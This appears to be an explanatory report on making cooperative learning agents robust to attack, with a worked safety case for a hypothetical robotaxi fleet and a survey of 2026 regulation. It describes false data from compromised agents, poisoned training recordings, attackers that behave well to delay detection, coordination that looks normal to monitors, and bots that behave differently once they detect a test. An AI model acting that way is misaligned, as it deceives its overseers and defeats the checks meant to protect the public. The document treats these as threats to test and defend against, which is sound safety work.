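A team that prepares for the worst may stop cooperating. If a car at a junction assumes that every other driver wants a crash, it will always be safest waiting and will never get across. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* by giving each agent an initial belief about which teammates might be compromised, which it updates from what it observes.

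Suppose a car gives its partner a 10% chance of being hostile. A hostile partner pulls out of turn half the time, and a friendly one does so 5% of the time by mistake. After one such move, the probability of hostility is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

A second raises it to about 92%. The car can cooperate fully with partners that behave well and become cautious only with those that don't.

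Li and colleagues proved that, given enough time, this approach does at least as well against the worst attacker as a policy that cannot tell teammates apart. The proof relies on the agents eventually working out who is hostile, which an attacker can delay by behaving well. In the example, ten correct moves in a row would lower the agents' estimate that it is hostile from 10% to about 0.02%, so they would not expect a later betrayal. Agents can learn to allow for such tactics if the attacker uses them in training, but a single crash may be over before the agents can update their beliefs.

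The method also assumes that the attacker compromises at most one agent and cannot switch to another during an episode. In tests on StarCraft and simpler games, it performed better than earlier defences against random teammates, false observations and attackers that controlled an agent.

### Preparing for a range of environments

Another approach, distributionally robust learning, prepares a team for conditions that differ from those in its simulator, without training a separate attacker. Developers define a set of possible environments around the simulated one, and the agents learn value estimates that assume the worst environment in the set. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to teams that train with QMIX and similar methods.

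In the simplest version, the agents assume that at every step there is a probability ρ of something going as badly as possible, after which they earn nothing more. The team's value for a joint action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (1 − ρ) × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what would normally happen next. Suppose a team can earn 5 points now or 6 points one step later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 5.4, so the team waits. If ρ is 0.1, it is worth only 4.86, and the team takes the 5 points. A larger ρ makes the team more cautious.

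The agents have to prepare for the same worst case. If each prepares only for its own, one floor's heating controller might prepare for a cold snap and another's for a heatwave, and their actions would clash. Qu and colleagues therefore calculate every agent's values for the environment that is worst for the whole team.

They tested the method on simulated heating and cooling systems, training in one climate and season and testing in another. Their better version raised the average reward by 9% to 43% over ordinary training, depending on how the team combined its agents' values. The other version raised it by 4% to 25%, and some of the smaller gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. In StarCraft, a small ρ improved the win rate when the researchers added noise to observations, but a large ρ made the agents too cautious and lowered the win rate.

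This approach guarantees that the team's true expected reward is at least the calculated value, as long as the real environment belongs to the assumed set. The proof applies to exact values, which a trained network only approximates. An attacker also has little reason to stay within the set. With ρ = 0.1, the set covers interference that succeeds one time in ten at any given step, but not an attacker who waits until the critical moment and then succeeds every time. The experiments included changes of weather and random noise but no attacker who adapted to the team.

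### Whether fresh attacks still succeed

In StarCraft, each round of retraining has removed known weaknesses but left others. ROMANCE resisted the older learned attack but lost to the wolfpack attack, and WALL, which resisted the wolfpack attack, lost to the one that splits up the team. Nobody yet knows how IBAL would do against an attack designed to defeat it, because its developers tested it only against older attacks and new runs of their own.

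The same thing happened in Go, where conditions for a defence were better: the rules are fixed, and the programs play far above human level and are trained to beat an adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including many rounds of attack and retraining, against opponents that had learned to beat such programs with odd tactics. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences. Most of the new attacks were variations on an old one involving a ring of connected stones, so the programs had not learned to resist the general tactic. Go has two opposing players instead of a cooperative team, but the result makes it hard to believe that a few rounds of retraining would be enough for a fleet of cars on public roads.

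Retraining can still be worth doing, because an attacker who has to invent a new method needs more skill and practice than one who can copy a published attack. The broader defences also helped against disturbances that were not part of their training, including the loss of a teammate, which is probably more common than sabotage.

### What a passed test shows

An attack that works repeatedly proves that the system has a weakness under the stated threat model, but a passed test shows only that a particular search, at a given level of effort, did not find one. Random tests support the 3/n bound on the failure rate only for conditions like those sampled. Guaranteeing that the system withstands every attack of a given size requires certified robustness.

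Developers can check whether a team did well because it is strong or because the search for attacks was weak. One way is to run the same search against a team they know to be fragile. The ordinary QMIX team won 79% of its games under the random attack, so a new team's 80% win rate in that test is almost no evidence of robustness. Developers can also give the search more time. If the damage keeps growing, the search has not yet found the worst attack. When several searches disagree, the most damaging result counts, because an average would hide it.

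After the team is retrained, the attacker has to start again against the finished team, as the free-riders did in *Learning to Contest*, because replaying the old attack tests only whether the team has learned to counter that attack. The new attack is better designed by people who didn't build the defence, since its developers may test it against the same idea of an attacker they built it around.

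Each new version needs the old tests as well as the new ones, because retraining changes the whole network. A team that learns to resist false messages may lose some of its resistance to a member that works against it. A fleet that updates its software every few weeks would have to repeat the full set of tests each time.

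## What a safety assurance case would have to show

A safety assurance case states one main claim about a system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. Regulators need this because they can't tell from test results alone whether a fleet is acceptably safe. The case also has to explain which attacks the tests covered, why those were the right ones, and what protects the public from the rest.

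New United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show through a documented safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 robotaxis in one city. The cars share what their sensors detect, and every month the company retrains their common driving policy on recordings from the whole fleet.

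### The main claim

The UN benchmark compares a car with a driver. This misses failures that happen together, because human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose the company's cars stall ten times a day on average. If the stalls are unrelated, the city will hardly notice. If all 1,000 cars stall together on one day in every hundred, the average is the same, but ambulances can't get through. The main claim therefore needs a limit on simultaneous harm as well as an average:

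*On the streets and in the weather that its approval covers, the fleet injures people no more often per mile than competent and careful human drivers would, and does not block any emergency route for more than five minutes. Both statements hold even while an attacker who controls up to three of the cars is trying to make them false.*

The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to choose real ones. Even the human benchmark leaves room for judgement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN working papers, describes proposed guidance that would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark.

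Six smaller claims support the main one:

1. The threat model covers the attackers that the company can reasonably expect.
2. One compromised car can do only limited harm.
3. Three compromised cars working together can do only limited harm.
4. The company detects attacks quickly and recovers from them.
5. If many cars have to stop at once, they stop safely.
6. All of this remains true after each retraining.

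### Why three cars?

The company has to justify the limit of three. Useful evidence would include the results of outsiders' attempts to break into a car, a list of everyone who can sign software, and a count of how many cars an attacker could reach through each security key or supplier's component. If one software flaw gives access to all 1,000 cars, the limit is meaningless, so the outsiders' main job should be to look for such a flaw.

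Researchers have not reported an attack on shared perception in public service, so the company cannot estimate from past attacks how often one will happen. Safety engineers normally calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of an accident by the harm it does. Because the frequency of these attacks is unknown and could change suddenly, the safety case has to rely mostly on showing that the harm would be limited.

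The company should also list the events that would make the threat model out of date, such as the theft of a copy of the driving policy.

### Harm from one compromised car

A simple formula gives a target for testing:

expected collisions per attack = r × T × c

Here r is the number of other cars that the compromised car reaches each minute, T is the number of minutes until the company shuts it out, and c is the chance that a car it reaches will crash as a result. Suppose r is 2 and T is 10, so the attacker reaches 20 cars. If the company wants no more than one collision per 100 attacks, c must be at most 0.01/20, or 1 in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 6,000 simulated attacks on individual cars without a crash to support this with 95% confidence. The May 2026 study that shifted a real car's apparent position included 22 runs in which the victim could react.

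The 6,000 runs should include attacks designed by several independent teams. For simple components, such as the following-distance override, a proof can replace some of the testing.

The simulator also has to be realistic. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool. Most importantly for this fleet, simulated sensors, trackers and planners would have to react to false data as the real ones do. Showing this would take track tests with full-size cars running the company's own software, and very few such tests have been published.

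A compromised car can do slower damage through its recordings, which help to train the next policy. The company could cap each car's share of the training data at 0.5%, and should apply that cap within each type of event. If the cap applied only to the total, three compromised cars could supply at most 1.5% of the data, but that could still include 30 of the fleet's only 100 recordings of some rare manoeuvre. To check that the cap works, testers could plant harmful recordings in a copy of the data, retrain, and measure how the new policy drives.

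### Harm from several cars

Suppose each car uses data from four partners. An attacker can drive all three compromised cars to the same junction, where they outnumber the one honest partner. If the three were scattered at random among 1,000 cars, the chance that all three would be among a given car's four partners would be about 1 in 41 million. The company therefore can't rely on random placement in its tests, and has to put the compromised cars where they do the most harm and have them send coordinated false data.

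An assurance case also can't get the result for three compromised cars by tripling the result for one. Zhu and colleagues proved an upper limit on added safety cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, and some defences against false perception data work against one attacker but fail against two. The closest published test used up to four attackers, but they acted independently, and it measured detection accuracy rather than crashes.

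The company should also test with four and ten compromised cars, although its claim covers only up to three. A fleet that copes with three but fails completely with four has no margin if the threat model is slightly wrong.

### Detection and recovery

The ten minutes in the formula is only an assumption until the company tests it. Testers could feed false data into the live monitoring system, without affecting any real car, on days the monitoring staff don't know in advance. The slowest responses matter most. Suppose staff catch 19 of 20 simulated attacks in 2 minutes each and the last one in 100 minutes. The average is 6.9 minutes, which is below ten, but in the slowest case a real attacker would have reached 200 cars.

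The European Commission has tested some general warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such measures could show that a fleet's driving has become riskier, but not that false data caused the change or which car sent the data.

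Recovery takes longer than shutting out one car, because the company also has to remove the attacker's recordings and may need to go back to an earlier policy. Suppose an attacker begins staging manoeuvres in March and the company finds out in June. The last clean policy is February's, which lacks three months of security fixes and was not trained on the city's new road layouts. The company would need to know which recordings were used to train each version, and have evidence that the February version was still safe to use. The studies of shared perception measure how well a defence detects false data, but none measures the whole process from the first false data to the return to a clean policy.

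### Stopping the whole fleet

After Waymo's cars added to the congestion in San Francisco's 2025 blackout, two specialists called for stricter regulation, according to a Reuters report republished by Cyprus Mail. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to require proof that a company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted them to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both wanted extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

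In the hypothetical city, recovery crews would be too slow to meet the five-minute limit on blocking emergency routes. If 100 cars stall and ten crews can each move three an hour, the last car waits more than three hours. The cars must be able to clear the road themselves, using a backup pull-over system. The company could test this in a simulation of the whole fleet, then confirm the results in a live night drill with some of the cars. The tests should include an attacker who deliberately triggers the backup system.

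The UN's current work mostly treats this problem one car at a time. Under the new rules, a car that can't continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a September 2026 paper from Canada, possible ways to do this include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. The working group has deferred the question of what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice for one faulty car but very bad if a hundred cars do it on a ring road.

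The requirements for remote help are also unsettled. According to a proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means disabling the system from outside. A British paper from October suggests possible requirements for cars that expect remote support but don't receive it, as happened in San Francisco.

### Keeping the case valid after retraining

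Evidence about a policy applies only to the version that the company tested, so the company has to repeat its attack tests, with newly trained attackers, on each release. But repeating a test gives bad versions more chances to pass it. A policy that crashes in exactly 1 in 2,000 attacks has a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 runs without a crash. If twelve monthly releases were all that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is

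1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To bring this down to 5% for the whole year, the company would need about 10,900 clean runs per release instead of 6,000. It should also replace some of the test scenarios each month and keep the test scenarios hidden from the training team. Otherwise, developers may tune the policy to the test.

Small changes can add up without triggering a full review. Suppose each release accepts a gap in traffic that is 0.05 seconds shorter than before, and company rules require a full review only for changes of 0.1 seconds or more. After eight releases, the cars accept gaps 0.4 seconds shorter without a full review. The company can prevent this by comparing each release with the last fully reviewed version rather than with the previous release.

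While an update spreads through a fleet, old and new versions share the road, so the company has to test them together as well. It also has to know which version each car is running. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. On August 1, outdated code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

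Releasing a new policy to ten cars before the rest limits the damage from ordinary faults. It protects less well against an attacker, who can wait until all 1,000 cars have the update. A ten-car release also can't reveal a problem that appears only when hundreds of cars interact.

Regulators have not settled how large an update must be before a vehicle needs a new approval, and the question is on the UN working group's list for its next phase. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would suit a fleet that retrains every month. Authorities would also need to see the results of the company's attack tests, because an audit can establish that the company always runs them without establishing that the latest policy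 passes.

### Why separate approvals don't add up

Suppose two companies' cars share data in the same city. Company A's cars send the message "clear" when they detect nothing in an area. Company B's cars take "clear" to mean that the sender can see the whole area and it is empty. Each fleet is safe in its own tests, where every car uses the word the same way. On the road, a lorry blocks one of A's cars from seeing a crossing. The car reports the crossing as clear, and one of B's cars relies on that report and hits a pedestrian.

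Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give several reasons why individually safe agents can form an unsafe group. Agents hold different information, networks amplify small disturbances, and the shared environment that lets agents coordinate also lets an attacker reach them. They add that harmful coordination can look exactly like normal behaviour, even to someone who sees every message. An authority that approves each agent separately therefore can't always rely on monitoring their messages afterwards to catch harmful coordination.

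Testing every combination of driving software quickly becomes impractical. With v versions on the road, there are v(v + 1)/2 pairings, counting each version with itself. If four companies each have two versions on the road, there are 36 pairings, and four cars meeting at a junction could be running any of 330 combinations. These counts exclude variations in the weather, the road or the attacker.

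Separate approvals could still support the safety case if each one specified what the car needs from other cars and how it will behave in return. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Suppose all cars in a scheme agree never to slow by more than 6 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, a car can safely follow 10 metres behind another, because it travels 10 metres before it starts braking and both cars need the same distance to brake.

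Such a contract also shows how one agent's learning can invalidate the safety evidence for another. Suppose the company in front retrains its policy, and its cars now brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance rises to 18.3 metres. If the car in front brakes that hard, a car still following at 10 metres will hit it at a relative speed of about 7 metres per second (16 miles per hour), even though the following car's software hasn't changed and its approval is still valid. The braking limit therefore has to be set outside the learned policy, where retraining can't alter it, or every company has to warn the others before its limit changes.

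### When nobody owns the whole population

The robotaxi company can simulate all its own cars together, but a trading firm has no access to its rivals' bots, and an exchange sees the orders but not the code behind them. No single party can make the main claim for the whole market, so the firms and the exchange would have to divide the claim between them.

A firm could claim that its bot will lose no more than a stated amount and place no more than a stated volume of orders, whatever other traders do, and support this with run-time limits and attack tests. An exchange could claim that it will detect manipulation and halt trading before prices move too far. Only a regulator with data from many firms and exchanges could say whether the mix of bots in the market is likely to herd or collude.

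The threat model also changes, because an attacker can trade against bots without compromising any of them. Assuming a limit of three compromised members therefore makes little sense here. It is more useful to assume a limit on how much money the attacker is willing to lose, such as $10 million.

EU exchanges already have to offer their members a simulated market in which to test trading algorithms. A population test would go further by running many firms' actual bots together in that market, with an attacker among them. Firms could submit their bots as sealed programs, so the exchange would see only their orders. The Bank of England's herding simulations are a step in this direction, but they use simulated traders.

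The results wouldn't stay current for long. If 50 firms each update their bots once every 30 days, at unrelated times, the chance that none of them changes on a given day is

(29/30)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

A test of one exact mix of bots is therefore probably out of date the next day. It would be more useful to vary the mix, for example by doubling the share of trend followers, and find out which mixes are dangerous. Regulators could then watch for the market moving towards a dangerous mix, though they would still depend on firms reporting what kind of bot they run.

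### What the law requires in December 2026

Current rules cover many parts of this assurance case, but none of the rules and standards compared here expressly requires testing a whole population of learning agents with an attacker inside it.

| Rule or standard | Status on December 5, 2026 | Tests against an attacker | Tests of interacting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In force | Yes, of security measures | No |
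| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Awaiting entry into force | No set test for attacks on the driving policy | Traffic scenarios, not whole fleets |
| UL 4600, safety cases | Voluntary | No set test | No set test |
| ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle cybersecurity | Voluntary | Penetration testing is one recommended method | No |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended function | Voluntary | No, it leaves attacks to other standards | Traffic scenarios, not whole fleets |
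| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, algorithmic trading | In force | No set test | Stressed markets, not other firms' bots |
| US market access rule | In force | No | No |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Duties start December 2, 2027 | Requires resistance to attacks but sets no test | No |

Regulation 155 comes closest to addressing the threat to shared perception. Its list of threats includes false messages from other vehicles and a single attacker posing as many vehicles. Manufacturers must assess these risks and test their protections, but authorities approve one vehicle type at a time. Its companion, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects an existing approval.

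A UN forum adopted the automated-driving rules in June 2026 in two versions. Regulation 185 is the binding version. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement do so. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that each country has to write into its own law. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, and its road safety regulator is updating voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

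Japan's representative explained that the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority could therefore ask for attack tests on a whole fleet as part of a safety case, but a manufacturer could argue that they are unnecessary. The original texts did not address connectivity between vehicles or remote assistance, both central to the hypothetical fleet. The group that will work on these gaps first meets on December 7 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

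The voluntary standards leave a gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers who exploit security weaknesses. An attack that shifts a car's position in shared data involves both problems, because the attacker exploits a limitation of the perception network. If a company gives the two standards to separate teams, neither might test for it. UL 4600, which sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, could bring the two together, but it leaves the company to decide which evidence is sufficient.

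EU firms must test a trading algorithm before using it and after every material change. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It is the clearest official statement of the retraining problem, but it is not binding.

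ESMA also describes the required stress test, in which a firm's systems must handle twice their highest volume of the past six months. This tests only capacity, so a bot could process every message on time and still trade on a spoofed order as if it were genuine. When a firm's program splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the total as well as each part. ESMA's briefing does not include a similar check on the combined total across firms whose bots are all selling at once.

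The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that are plainly wrong or exceed a customer's credit limit. It was the basis for a $12 million penalty against Knight Capital. The rule limits the damage a manipulated trading bot can do, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether bots can be manipulated.

The EU AI Act goes further on attacks, requiring developers of high-risk systems to protect them against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties would probably apply to learned speed limits like those on Interstate 24 if an EU country used them. Robotaxis come mainly under vehicle law, and ESMA notes that the Act does not currently classify algorithmic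 trading as high-risk.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Companies can object that a case like this costs too much, though a large operator could afford the simulations. If each attack takes five minutes of computing, 10,900 of them take about 900 hours, or nine hours on 100 machines. Hiring skilled attackers and running track tests and fleet drills would cost far more, and a firm with 20 cars could not pay for all of them. Koopman and Cummings' proposal to tie extra requirements to fleet size would help, and ESMA similarly expects more testing from firms with more complex trading. Duplication also adds some costs. Vehicle industry groups complained in September that a proposed change to cybersecurity approvals would require the same management system to be approved two or three times. Authorities could avoid this by accepting one another's audits while still requiring separate evidence on how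 the systems interact.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a published list of successful attacks would help criminals and a trading firm's bot is worth little once rivals understand it. A company could publish its claims, threat model and overall results while showing the details only to the regulator and an independent assessor. That works less well when several companies supply one vehicle. A British paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Testing sealed trading bots in a shared simulator would protect trade secrets, but a bot might behave differently once it detected the test, so regulators would have to compare its simulated orders with its real ones.

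Delaying a safer version can lead to deaths. Suppose the hypothetical fleet drives a million miles a week and seriously injures one person every 5 million miles, and an update would cut that rate by 10%. Each week of delay would then lead to an average of 0.02 additional serious injuries. Suppose also that a faulty update would seriously injure two people before the company withdrew it, and that an extra week of testing would catch half of all faulty updates. The extra week would then prevent an average of one serious injury per faulty update, so it is worthwhile if more than one update in 50 is faulty. An operator could estimate that share from its own history of withdrawn versions.

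The same reasoning supports releasing an update quickly when it closes a hole that attackers are already using. The company could release the fix after a short test and switch off data sharing between cars until it had finished the remaining tests. In the meantime, the cars would detect less of their surroundings and might have to drive more slowly.
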